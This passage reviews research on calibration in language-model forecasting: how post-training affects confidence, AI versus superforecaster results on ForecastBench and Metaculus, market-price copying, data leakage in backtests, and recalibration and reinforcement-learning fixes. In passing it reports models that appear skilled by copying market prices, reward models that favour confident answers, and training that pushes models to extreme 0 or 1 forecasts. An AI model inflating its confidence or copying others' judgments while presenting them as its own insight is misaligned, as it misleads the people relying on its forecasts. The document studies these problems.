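Better evidence comes from comparing a model before and after part of its training. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next word of existing text. They then train it to follow instructions and answer as an assistant. This second stage usually includes showing people pairs of answers, asking which they prefer, and rewarding the model for producing the preferred kind.

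In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) trace the suspicion that the second stage harms calibration to a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, and OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. This work suggested that pretrained models were generally well calibrated and that training on human preferences made their calibration worse.

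Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six open models in both their pretrained and finished versions. The models answered multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects, and the researchers read the probability of each option directly from the model's internal output. Training after pretraining raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but it also raised ECE by 0.131. Putting the questions in a chat format raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 0.027. Together, these changes worsened the average Brier score from 0.153 to 0.232, even though the models got more answers right. Nel describes the same pattern, but with confusion over what the numbers mean.

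Pretraining penalises overconfidence. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Like the Brier score, it is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. Nel's suggestion that the standard training objective fails to penalise misplaced confidence therefore cannot be right for pretraining.

Training on preferences removes the safeguard because the reward depends on which answers people like. If people prefer assured answers, the model learns to sound assured. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe two more specific explanations from 2025. Leng and colleagues examined reward models, which learn to predict people's preferences and are then used in place of them during training. These models often scored confident answers higher whether or not they were correct. Xiao and colleagues attributed overconfidence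 to what they call preference collapse, in which the model concentrates its probability on the favoured answer and gives too little to others that may be right.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that models express more confidence in answers presented as their own. They showed models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Confidence was on average 16 to 27 points higher, depending on how they asked, when the chat presented the answer as the model's own than when the same answer appeared to come from the user.

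These results come from questions with known answers, and from models much smaller than the leading ones. The comparison covers the whole second stage of training, so it does not isolate the effect of human preferences. In all three families of models, the larger finished version was better calibrated than the smaller one, so the results do not support the idea that size makes calibration worse. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, ECE was 0.421 for the small version and 0.245 for the large one.

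At least one leading model is well calibrated on some tasks. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 got 83.8% of its answers right with an average confidence of 83.8% and an ECE of 0.027. The paper still treats capability and calibration as separate, because cheaper models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were much less well calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6 also went through the second stage of training, so that stage does not always leave a model overconfident.

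Newer models also go through training that rewards long reasoning, which may make them express doubt more often without making them better judges of when they are wrong. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) compared small open models with and without this training, using another AI model to label 15,282 written answers. The reasoning models expressed doubt in 25% to 85% of answers, depending on the test, compared with 4% to 28% for the others. But their confidence matched the strength of their reasoning no more often. On one set of mathematics problems, it did so in 66% of answers, compared with 68% for the ordinary models. The labelling model could see the correct answers, which may have affected whether it judged confidence to be justified.

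### People and models on the same tasks

If models inherit overconfidence from human writing, they and people should be similarly overconfident on the same task. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared them on five tasks, two of which were real forecasts. In the first forecast, 502 people predicted the winners of professional football games and estimated how many they would get right. They picked 60.6% of the winners and expected to pick 58.7%. ChatGPT picked 66.4% and expected 67.1%, while Google's Bard picked 56.7% and expected 65.7%. The second forecast was of the winners of nine Academy Awards. People got 3.7 right and expected 4.3, ChatGPT got 5.2 and expected 5.8, and Google's Gemini got 6.1 and expected 6.1.

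The models made only 134 to 150 predictions on each task, so some of these differences may be luck. Across all five tasks, Cash and colleagues made 24 comparisons between models and people of how close expected scores were to actual scores. The models were closer in 13, equally close in four and further off in seven. Models and people were both usually overconfident, but the results do not show that models are more so.

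Some of the models were worse than people at judging their own performance after a task. Cash and colleagues asked people and models to guess what 20 rough sketches depicted, and to estimate their scores before and after, without telling them the answers. People got 12.4 right on average, and their estimate fell from 13.1 beforehand to 12.9 afterwards. ChatGPT got 12.5 right, but its estimate rose from 13.2 to 16.1. Gemini recognised fewer than one of the 20 sketches on average, but its estimate rose from 10 to 14. Of these comparisons, this one is closest to Oskamp's result, because the two models' confidence rose as they worked through the material, and their accuracy didn't justify the rise. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, estimated its score more accurately afterwards than beforehand on both of the tasks it took. All these models date from early 2025 or before.

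*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on trivia, logic, reading and other tasks. Don Moore, who led the study of the IARPA tournament, co-wrote it. On average, the models were 88% confident and right 79% of the time. Like people, they were overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard–easy effect.

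To vary only the difficulty of the task, the researchers gave models a person's sex and current age and asked for the age at death. The models also gave the probability that their guess would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers took the correct probability from US life tables. The models' confidence rose as the range widened, but by less than it should have. They were 34.2% confident that a guess was within one year, when the correct probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% confident that it was within 20 years, when the correct probability was 92.0%.

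The hard–easy effect complicates the view that more capable models mostly become more confident. If a model's confidence changes too little with difficulty, the model will look overconfident on any sufficiently hard test, and forecasting questions are hard. A more capable model should find the same questions easier, which would tend to reduce its overconfidence.

Michael and colleagues' results for reasoning models also point the opposite way from Nel's. On the lifespan questions, reasoning models scored 54.2% with 53.5% confidence, while ordinary chat models scored 52.8% with 66.5% confidence, so only the chat models were clearly overconfident. This comparison is no better controlled than Nel's, because the two groups also differ in size, age and developer.

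Michael and colleagues tested no people, so the similarity they see between models and people rests on earlier human experiments. Moore has designed two direct comparisons, both listed on the Social Science Prediction Platform, where researchers collect predictions of a study's results. In *Overconfidence in people and LLMs*, Moore (2026) plans to ask people and models for a range of possible values and check whether the range is too narrow. In *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*, people and models guess how other people answered a survey and then estimate how well they did. Neither listing includes results.

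### Forecasting growth that may stop

The most direct evidence that capability can harm forecasts comes from predicting quantities that grow faster and faster and may suddenly stop. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked up to 30 models for a range of values instead of one probability. Each model gave five values, with a 10% chance that the outcome would fall below the lowest and a 10% chance that it would exceed the highest. The paper's score in effect averages the Brier score over every possible cut-off, so setting the highest value far too high makes the score much worse.

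In one experiment, models forecast the course of 50 simulated epidemics from unlabelled numbers covering only the rising phase. A public-health intervention then brought cases down. Models that scored higher on a general capability index made worse forecasts (rank correlation −0.62). When the numbers rose in a straight line before a similar fall, more capable models did better (+0.61). In the epidemics, the more capable models had detected the accelerating growth and extended it too far.

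The same thing happened with COVID-19 cases, US house prices and hyperinflation, but Merrill and colleagues had picked those examples because the growth had ended. Their measles data avoid this problem because they cover 1,339 seasons in US states and territories from 1928 to 1962, whether or not there was a large outbreak. More capable models forecast measles better two weeks ahead (+0.64) and worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41).

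Merrill and colleagues compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, each with and without the second stage of training, to separate the effect of size from the effect of that stage. Both greater size and the second stage made long-range forecasts of the simulated epidemics worse. The second stage multiplied the error at least tenfold in 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one.

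Models that could recall the relevant history did not always forecast well. When asked directly about the hyperinflations, models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. When forecasting Brazilian prices for the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise them but still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high. For COVID-19, however, giving models the country and start date was enough for the more capable ones to forecast better than the less capable ones again.

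These errors differ from the overconfidence in KalshiBench. The capable models overestimated the chance that growth would continue, but their forecasts did not express more certainty. They raised the top of their ranges and left the bottom where it was, which made the ranges wider. Whether greater capability hurts also depends on the kind of forecast. Merrill and colleagues ran a strategy game in which computer players built rival empires, and asked models to predict each empire's wealth, territory and population. On the longest forecasts, more capable models gave worse ranges (−0.42), but on yes-or-no questions about the same games, they had better Brier scores (+0.45).

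## The view that language models forecast better as they know more

In Merrill and colleagues' strategy game, more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions. The same has happened with questions about real events, where the best AI systems have closed most or all of the gap with expert human forecasters since 2024. Some doubters have changed their minds. Robert de Neufville, who writes a newsletter on forecasting, argued in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later, de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, thought they were close. (De Neufville was by then working with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters.)

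De Neufville's explanation is that people rely on judgment because they don't have time to analyze every question fully, whereas an AI system can base almost every part of a forecast on past frequencies and original documents. For recent tournament questions, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. Such information bears directly on the answer, as the labelled handwriting samples did in Fischhoff and Slovic's experiment, so it should raise accuracy along with confidence.

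Scott Alexander made the best-known case for this view in July 2026, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. Some of the evidence is hard to assess. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, but people whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it. A bot came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, but that contest had only about 50 questions. Better evidence comes from two larger contests, ForecastBench and FutureEval, which compare AI forecasts of future events with those of skilled people.

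### How ForecastBench compares people and models

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs ForecastBench, puts 500 questions to AI systems every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates and public data series. One example, from Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, is whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain world record a month later. The other half are market questions, which FRI takes from Polymarket and three other forecasting platforms. One was whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties between June and September 2025. The two halves count equally towards the final score.

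FRI keeps two rankings. The baseline ranking is for ordinary models without tools or market prices. The tournament ranking allows search, combinations of models and any other aid. FRI shows tournament entrants the market price from about ten days before their forecasts are due.

Entrants rarely answer the same questions as the people they are compared with. The superforecasters' scores come from 39 people who forecast once, on 21 July 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came out seven months later and answered none of the same questions. FRI therefore adjusts the Brier scores for difficulty. On dataset questions, a statistical model uses everyone's scores to estimate how hard each question was and how good each forecaster is. Language models that answered both older and newer questions allow an indirect comparison between the superforecasters and the latest systems. The comparison becomes less reliable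 as the chain of models connecting them gets longer.

On market questions, FRI adjusts a forecaster's squared error by subtracting the squared error of the market's price on the day the forecasts were due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post that recomputes the scores from FRI's files, reports that the superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their 57 settled market questions and the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. FRI then adds the average market error across all questions to return to the usual Brier scale.

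That last step can mislead anyone who compares published scores from different months. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters scored 80.3 on the Brier Index for market questions, while the leading AI system scored 75.8. By August, the ranking showed the superforecasters at 75.6 and the leading AI system at 76.6. The superforecasters had made no new forecasts, but their index fell because the average market error had risen by 37% as more questions were settled.

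### From a clear gap to a statistical tie

In the 2024 round, the superforecasters beat the best model by a margin that chance would produce less than once in a thousand tries. The median forecast from members of the public came second, ahead of every model. By October 2025, the public had fallen to 22nd. Bastani and colleagues gave the superforecasters an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 and GPT-4.5, the best model, 0.101. GPT-4, released two years before GPT-4.5, scored 0.131. The researchers estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year and would match the superforecasters in November 2026 if the trend continued, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

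FRI then opened the tournament ranking to outside teams. In January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that two of these teams had tied for second place, 0.017 behind the superforecasters. One, xAI, gave an early version of its Grok 4.20 model the question and search tools, and averaged eight forecasts. The other, the forecasting company Cassi, followed much the same steps as Halawi and colleagues' system, but with newer models. Bastani and colleagues predicted that models would match the superforecasters on dataset questions in June, on market questions in August and overall in November.

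All three came slightly early. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. Cassi also ranked above superforecasters on market questions, which FRI had not previously reported for any AI system. Seventeen entries ranked above superforecasters in early results that covered only dataset questions.

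"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". FRI tested whether each system could be exactly as accurate as the superforecasters and have scored differently by chance. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two entries, and 0.14 for DeepMind's. A p-value of 0.14 means that two equally good forecasters would differ by at least the observed amount, in the same direction, about one time in seven. But a small sample can give high p-values even when a real difference exists, and half the superforecasters' score comes from 57 questions. By Dominus's calculation, the 95% interval for their adjusted market score runs from −0.035 to −0.002, a width equal to about two years of progress at 0.016 a year.

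### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

FutureEval is a series of tournaments run by Metaculus, the forecasting website that also hosts the Cup. Developers enter bots, programs that use language models to research and answer questions automatically. According to Metaculus's report on the spring 2026 season, 173 bots answered 297 questions. Some questions were yes-or-no, some were multiple-choice, and some had numerical answers, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chose for their records on the site, answered 99 of the questions.

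Metaculus compares a team of ten bots with the team of ten professionals. It picks the bots by their scores on the questions that the professionals did not answer, so a bot can't join the team through luck on the questions that decide the match. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members'. The professionals' forecasts stay hidden from the bots. For each question, Metaculus computes a head-to-head score:

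100 × ln(bot team's probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for what happened)

A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals gave the actual outcome a higher probability. If they gave it 80% and the bots gave it 65.5%, the bots score −20. Logarithmic scoring penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. If the bots give 1% to something that happens and the professionals give it 10%, the bots score −230 on that question, which lowers their average over 99 questions by 2.3 points.

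| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Bots' probability for what happened if the professionals gave it 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 71.5% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 73.2% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 67.0% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 65.5% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 79.0% |
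| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 | 79.8% |

The summer figure comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December. The interval in the last row follows from Wilson's p-value of 0.935 for the difference between the teams.

The bots showed no clear progress through the first four seasons, as Metaculus said at the time. They then gained almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and the following spring. The intervals for those two seasons are far apart, so the gain is probably not due to chance. The further gain of one point by summer could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

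The results of the last two seasons don't prove that the teams are equal either. The spring interval is still consistent with a true lead of nearly five points for the professionals, equivalent to giving the actual outcome 80% when the bots give it 76%. The professionals also did better on 64% of the spring questions. If the teams had been evenly matched on each question, a split that uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. The average was close because the bots often won by more when they did win.

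Individual bots remain weaker than the team. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer four did. This may be partly because the professionals could see and discuss one another's forecasts, so each person's answer already drew on the group. A bigger team of bots is not necessarily better. Wilson reports that all 274 summer bots together scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the best ten.

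Some sceptics of further progress would also expect a tie with professionals. As Alexander notes, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They argue that chance limits how well anyone can predict such events and that skilled people are already close to that limit. If they are right, scores should level off about where they are now. Alexander expects to know which view is right within two years.

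### Disputes over parity

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, answered FRI's July announcement within about a week. Its reply, *Not So Fast*, objects that FRI compared AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from a single day in 2024. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, while Good Judgment's teams discuss questions and revise their answers. FRI had acknowledged that the human forecasts were old and promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

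FutureEval addresses much of this objection. Its professional forecasters make new forecasts each season, have three days for each question and can talk to one another. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as a contest where people still won by a large margin, which was true of the seasons published by then. The spring results, published in September, showed a near-tie. But because the professionals forecast each question over only a few days, FutureEval doesn't test whether people would beat the models by updating their forecasts over months.

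The ForecastBench comparison may even have favoured people. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post pointed out that the comparison was between a single model and the median of many superforecasters, and a median is usually more accurate than most of the forecasts that go into it. This matters less for the Cassi and xAI systems that reached parity, since they also combine several forecasts.

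A more serious objection is that FRI shows entrants market prices, which are accurate, so a model can score well by copying them without knowing anything about the event. Bastani and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4.5 was mostly copying the prices. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus calculated that a forecaster who always submitted the market price it was shown would have scored 70.9 on the Brier Index in August 2026. FRI's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price, little better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better to repeat the price than to adjust it. Dominus tested 527 entries, and 442 did significantly worse than the market. None reliably beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, since a few out of 527 will look good by luck.

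Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Considered alone, each beat the market by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.004 and 0.017). Dominus argues that these two results should be read without the correction because others had singled out both forecasters beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were ForecastBench's benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which FRI had singled out because it already topped the same ranking.

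Copying market prices can't explain the tie by itself, because the superforecasters saw the prices too. One wrote that a market price of 36% was "about right". The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6, both well above the 70.9 that copying would have scored. Even a system that looked up the newer price on the day forecasts were due and repeated it would have scored only 72.3.

Still, some apparent AI forecasting skill comes from other people's judgment, as reflected in market prices. Cassi's system compares its forecast with the market price and has a model reconsider if they differ a lot. In the January results, this step improved its score by nearly 0.01, and the gap to the superforecasters was 0.017. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) examined 25 ForecastBench rounds and found that leading models added almost no information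 to a liquid market's price, and that the amount did not increase with scale. Superforecasters added about ten times as much, although only one round of human forecasts was available.

Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test that compared forecasts of US interest-rate decisions from an AI system, the market and superforecasters. The AI did as well as the market, and its written reasoning showed that it had relied on market trackers. The superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 cut, they put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI had been below 90%. The September forecast is weak evidence of better judgment, because one correct call can't show that 100% was the right probability.

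Market questions, which both sides treat as the harder test, are often nearly settled when the systems receive them. According to Dominus, the market price is within five points of 0 or 100% on half of these questions. The average entrant does best relative to the market on the uncertain questions, where there is more room to improve on the price.

Leakage is another common reason to distrust claims that AI matches the best people. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that a backtest can reveal answers even if the model remembers nothing after its cutoff. Suppose a researcher in 2025 builds a backtest only from questions that are already settled, and includes one from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could be settled by 2025 only if she had died, and the answer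 must be No. At least 3.8% of Halawi and colleagues' questions could be settled within the test period in only one way.

Search can also leak later information, because web pages can be edited without a change to their publication dates. Paleka and colleagues restricted a search to January–September 2024 and got a page mentioning the Nobel Peace Prize that Nihon Hidankyo won that October. Even correctly dated results can hint at later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently showed the city's virology institute, probably because the pages people wanted during the pandemic had influenced the search engine's ranking.

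These problems affect several earlier claims of parity. In a 2026 review of its own and others' research, Metaculus lists a system that scored 0.0934 on 177 past questions, against 0.0952 for a human crowd. That result did not replicate on a different set of questions. Metaculus considers the AIA Forecaster study the most careful of these. That study's system scored 0.108 in a backtest, against 0.111 for superforecasters, but 1.65% of its search results leaked later information. The study's live test, with 64 questions, was too small to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's.

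ForecastBench and FutureEval avoid this problem by asking about the future, but they are vulnerable to another problem that Paleka and colleagues describe. A forecaster can assume that one candidate will win an election and make dozens of related forecasts accordingly. If the candidate wins, the forecaster may rank first, ahead of better-calibrated rivals. In a contest with hundreds of entries, the leader may be first partly because of such a bet. FutureEval's separate qualifying questions protect less against this if they depend on the same event as the questions in the final match.

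### What improved

Neither contest shows how much of the progress came from added knowledge. ForecastBench's early leaders were single models without access to news, while the systems that reached parity search the web and average several forecasts. Cassi also changed how its system gathers and organises information between January and July. Using market prices more would also raise the score.

FutureEval provides some evidence that the software around the models became more important. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which all use the same prompt, search for news and average five forecasts. One of them came second in the bot tournament in the second quarter of 2025. The best of them came 14th that autumn and 18th the next spring, as developers found better ways of organising the work. In its review, Metaculus estimates that the best of these designs improved forecasts by about as much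 as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

The simple bots also allow a cleaner comparison of models, and the newest model did not clearly do best. In spring 2026, using the same news service, GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points relative to the other simple bots, GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6, and OpenAI's much older o3 averaged 8.5. The intervals around these averages overlap, so the order may be due to chance. All eight models that Metaculus tried at two levels of reasoning effort scored higher at the higher level.

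The better scores mean that the systems became better at telling which events would happen (discrimination), better calibrated, or both. If they had only become more confident, their Brier scores would not have fallen, and their head-to-head scores would have suffered even more, because those scores penalize confident mistakes heavily. FRI's three announcements don't report discrimination and calibration separately, so they don't show which one improved or whether both did.

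Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* found that in the third quarter of 2024, the bot team had worse calibration and discrimination than the professionals. The bots' probabilities were also less consistent. On related questions where the chances of two outcomes should have added up to the chance of a third, the professionals' sum was 2% too high and the bots' was 24% too high.

When Metaculus fitted a recalibration rule to the bots' forecasts from the first two quarters of 2025, their Brier score on yes-or-no questions fell by 0.016. That drop equals a year's progress on ForecastBench, although the two contests use different questions. A large part of a year's improvement could therefore come from better calibration, with no gain in knowledge. Cassi told FRI that it doesn't recalibrate its system because current models are already broadly well calibrated, but de Neufville still finds AI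 forecasters sometimes too confident in their reasoning.

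## The view that confidence can be corrected separately from knowledge

Metaculus improved its bots' forecasts by applying one rule to every probability, without giving the bots new information about any question. Results like this support the view that overconfidence comes from the way a model turns what it knows into a probability. If so, a developer could correct overconfidence or underconfidence through training, or a user could adjust the probabilities afterwards, and the model would not need more facts. There is good evidence that such corrections can work, but it is much less certain that they keep working when the model or the questions change.

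### Adjusting probabilities after the fact

The usual rule for recalibration is called Platt scaling:

logit(p′) = a × logit(p) + b

Here p is the stated probability, p′ is the corrected one, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). The logit is 0 when p is 0.5, positive when p is higher and negative when p is lower. An a below 1 pulls forecasts towards 0.5, and an a above 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. A positive b raises all forecasts and a negative b lowers them. An analyst finds a and b by choosing the values that would have given the best score on questions with known outcomes.

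Forecaster C, from the earlier example, gave a probability of 0.9 to 50 questions, of which 60% resolved Yes, and 0.05 to another 50, of which 20% did. The logits of C's two probabilities are 2.20 and −2.94, and those of the observed frequencies are 0.41 and −1.39. If a is about 0.35 and b is about −0.36, the rule changes C's forecasts to 0.6 and 0.2, the same as B's, and the Brier score falls from 0.256 to 0.20.

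The rule can't improve how C ranks the questions. Because a is positive, a higher probability always stays higher after the correction, so C's AUC remains 0.71. The rule also can't separate questions to which C gave the same probability. Of the 50 questions at 0.9, 20 resolved No, and the correction moves all 50 to 0.6. C would need more information about the questions to give those 20 a lower probability than the other 30. Any increasing rule has the same two limits.

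Fifty questions is also a small sample for fitting a rule. If 30 out of 50 resolve Yes, the long-run frequency could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. An analyst who corrected 0.9 to 0.6 on this evidence might be off by 14 percentage points on the next set of questions.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

Alur and colleagues corrected the AIA Forecaster in the opposite direction because its models were underconfident. The models would give 0.6 to an event that deserved 0.85, or stop at 0.95 when the outcome was certain, with the explanation that something unexpected might happen. The researchers made the forecasts more extreme by setting b to 0 and a to √3 (about 1.73), a value that earlier theoretical work had proposed for combined forecasts. This turns 0.6 into 0.67 and 0.8 into 0.92.

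On 498 ForecastBench questions, the correction lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The superforecasters scored 0.1110, so the system beat them only after the correction. Part of the gain may come from another step, because 0.1076 is also the score of the complete system, in which a supervising model runs extra searches. Those searches alone lowered the score to 0.1125.

The AIA Forecaster had far more information than Nel's models, which answered from memory, yet it was underconfident and they were overconfident. This counts against the view that models mostly become more confident as they get more information. But the probabilities were also produced differently, since Nel took one answer from each model and Alur and colleagues averaged ten for the AIA Forecaster.

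Averaging the forecasts from several runs of a model improves the Brier score by the variance of those forecasts. For example, if two runs give 0.6 and 0.8 to an event that happens, their squared errors average 0.10, while the squared error of their mean, 0.7, is 0.09. If the event doesn't happen, the figures are 0.50 and 0.49. The mean does better by 0.01 in both cases, which is the variance of the two forecasts. On the ForecastBench questions, one run picked at random scored 0.1182 and the mean of ten scored 0.1140, which implies that runs on the same question typically differed from their mean by six or seven percentage points. Most of the benefit comes from the first few runs. Averaging is the easiest correction to use because it needs no resolved questions, but it can't remove an error that all the runs share.

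Averaging can also make forecasts too cautious. If ten runs each find a different piece of evidence for an event and each arrive at 0.7, their mean is 0.7, but someone who had all ten pieces would go higher. Superforecasters' combined forecasts are also underconfident, which suggests that this effect explains some of the hedging. Alur and colleagues compared their system with the median of several superforecasters and found that the best value of a for those medians was 1.72, almost exactly the value they had used for the models. The best value for their own system was higher, at 2.27.

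Alur and colleagues suspect that the hedging in individual answers comes from training on human preferences. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the stage of training that includes this made models more confident on exam questions. People may well prefer an assured answer about chemistry and a careful one about next year's election, which could explain the difference, but neither study tested this. Until someone does, it is safer to measure whether a forecaster is overconfident or underconfident than to assume either.

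### When a correction stops working

Adjusting confidence in the wrong direction makes forecasts worse. Moving a forecast from 0.6 to 0.67 improves the expected score only if such events happen more than about 63.5% of the time, halfway between the two numbers. If they happen exactly 60% of the time, the forecaster was already calibrated and the correction worsens the score.

Alur and colleagues tested how well a correction carries over to other questions. When they fitted a and b on ForecastBench itself, leaving out each question when correcting it, their system scored 0.1071. When they fitted the rule on Halawi and colleagues' older questions and applied it to ForecastBench, the system scored 0.1104, which kept about half of the improvement. They also tried isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never falls. It scored 0.1097 when fitted on ForecastBench and 0.1134 when fitted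 on the older questions, hardly better than no correction. A more flexible rule can more easily fit chance patterns in the questions used to fit it.

A year later, members of the same research group applied the same √3 correction to a newer model. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 a news search and asked it 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. The correction had seemed essential for the earlier system, but here it made the forecasts slightly worse, raising the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. A milder correction might have helped. The model, the search engine and the questions had all changed, so the result doesn't show which of them made the difference. Averaging ten runs still helped, lowering the score to 0.1417.

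Yuan and colleagues did better with a correction that uses the reasoning behind a forecast. They trained a small open model to read GPT-5.1's answers to a question and several related ones, such as whether a candidate would win by 1% or by 5%, and then give a new probability. This method scored 0.1375. When they removed the written reasoning and left only the questions and the numbers, most of the gain disappeared (0.1476). The full method was not clearly better than averaging ten runs (p = 0.21), but it made forecasts on related questions much more consistent.

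Results also vary between models within one test. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the computer scientist Kevin Murphy built a forecasting system that could run on different models. In preliminary tests, Platt scaling raised the Brier Index of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 by 1.5 points when the system did not see the crowd's forecast, and by 0.7 when it did. Giving each source of questions its own b raised these gains to 1.8 and 1.0. Separate values of b can change the ranking of questions from different sources, because they add information about how often each source's questions resolve Yes. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Murphy found no gain distinguishable from chance.

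### Training on what happened

Developers can also try to correct the model itself. They take questions that have already resolved, give the model only news from before a chosen date, and have it write out its reasoning and a probability several times. The reward for each answer is minus its squared error, or Brier score, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely and the others less likely. Because the Brier score is strictly proper, a model can maximise its expected reward only by giving the probability that its evidence supports, which training on human preferences does not guarantee.

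In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained an open model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 questions generated by a language model. They tested it on 1,265 later Polymarket questions, with news headlines for each.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
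| 14B model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| 14B model after training, seven runs combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model beat o1, which was probably ten to a hundred times larger, but was still far behind the market. Some of its gain came from combining seven runs. An earlier version, trained only on the 10,000 market questions, scored 0.199 with an ECE of 0.067.

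Training can make a model overconfident even with a proper score. The standard procedure divides the rewards for each question by their spread, so that every question counts about equally. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model answers once with 0.9 and once with 1. If the event happens, the answer of 1 scores better by 0.01. If it doesn't, the answer of 0.9 scores better by 0.19, which is enough to make 0.9 the better answer on average. The division makes these two gaps the same size, so training pushes the model towards 1, which scores better nine times out of ten. Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90% with the division, many of them exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% without it.

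Much of the improvement in these results comes from something other than better calibration. A later experiment by some of the same researchers measured calibration (ECE) and discrimination (AUC) separately. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions and tested it on 965 others. With the Brier score as the reward, the model's Brier score fell from 0.186 to 0.165, its ECE fell from 0.110 to 0.057 and its AUC rose from 0.725 to 0.751.

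If the gap between stated and observed frequencies were the same in every bin, miscalibration would equal the square of the ECE. It would then have fallen from 0.012 before training to 0.003 after, accounting for 0.009 of the total improvement of 0.021. This split is rough because the gaps differ between bins. But the higher AUC also suggests that better calibration doesn't explain all of the improvement, since no recalibration rule of the usual kind could have produced it. The model seems to have learned which evidence to give weight to as well as how confident to be.

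The choice of score also affected calibration. Turtel and colleagues compared five strictly proper scores, all of which in theory reward honest forecasts. Training with the logarithmic score gave the lowest ECE, at 0.043. Training with a score that concentrates on forecasts near 0.5 left the ECE at 0.095, not much better than before training. They trained most versions only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

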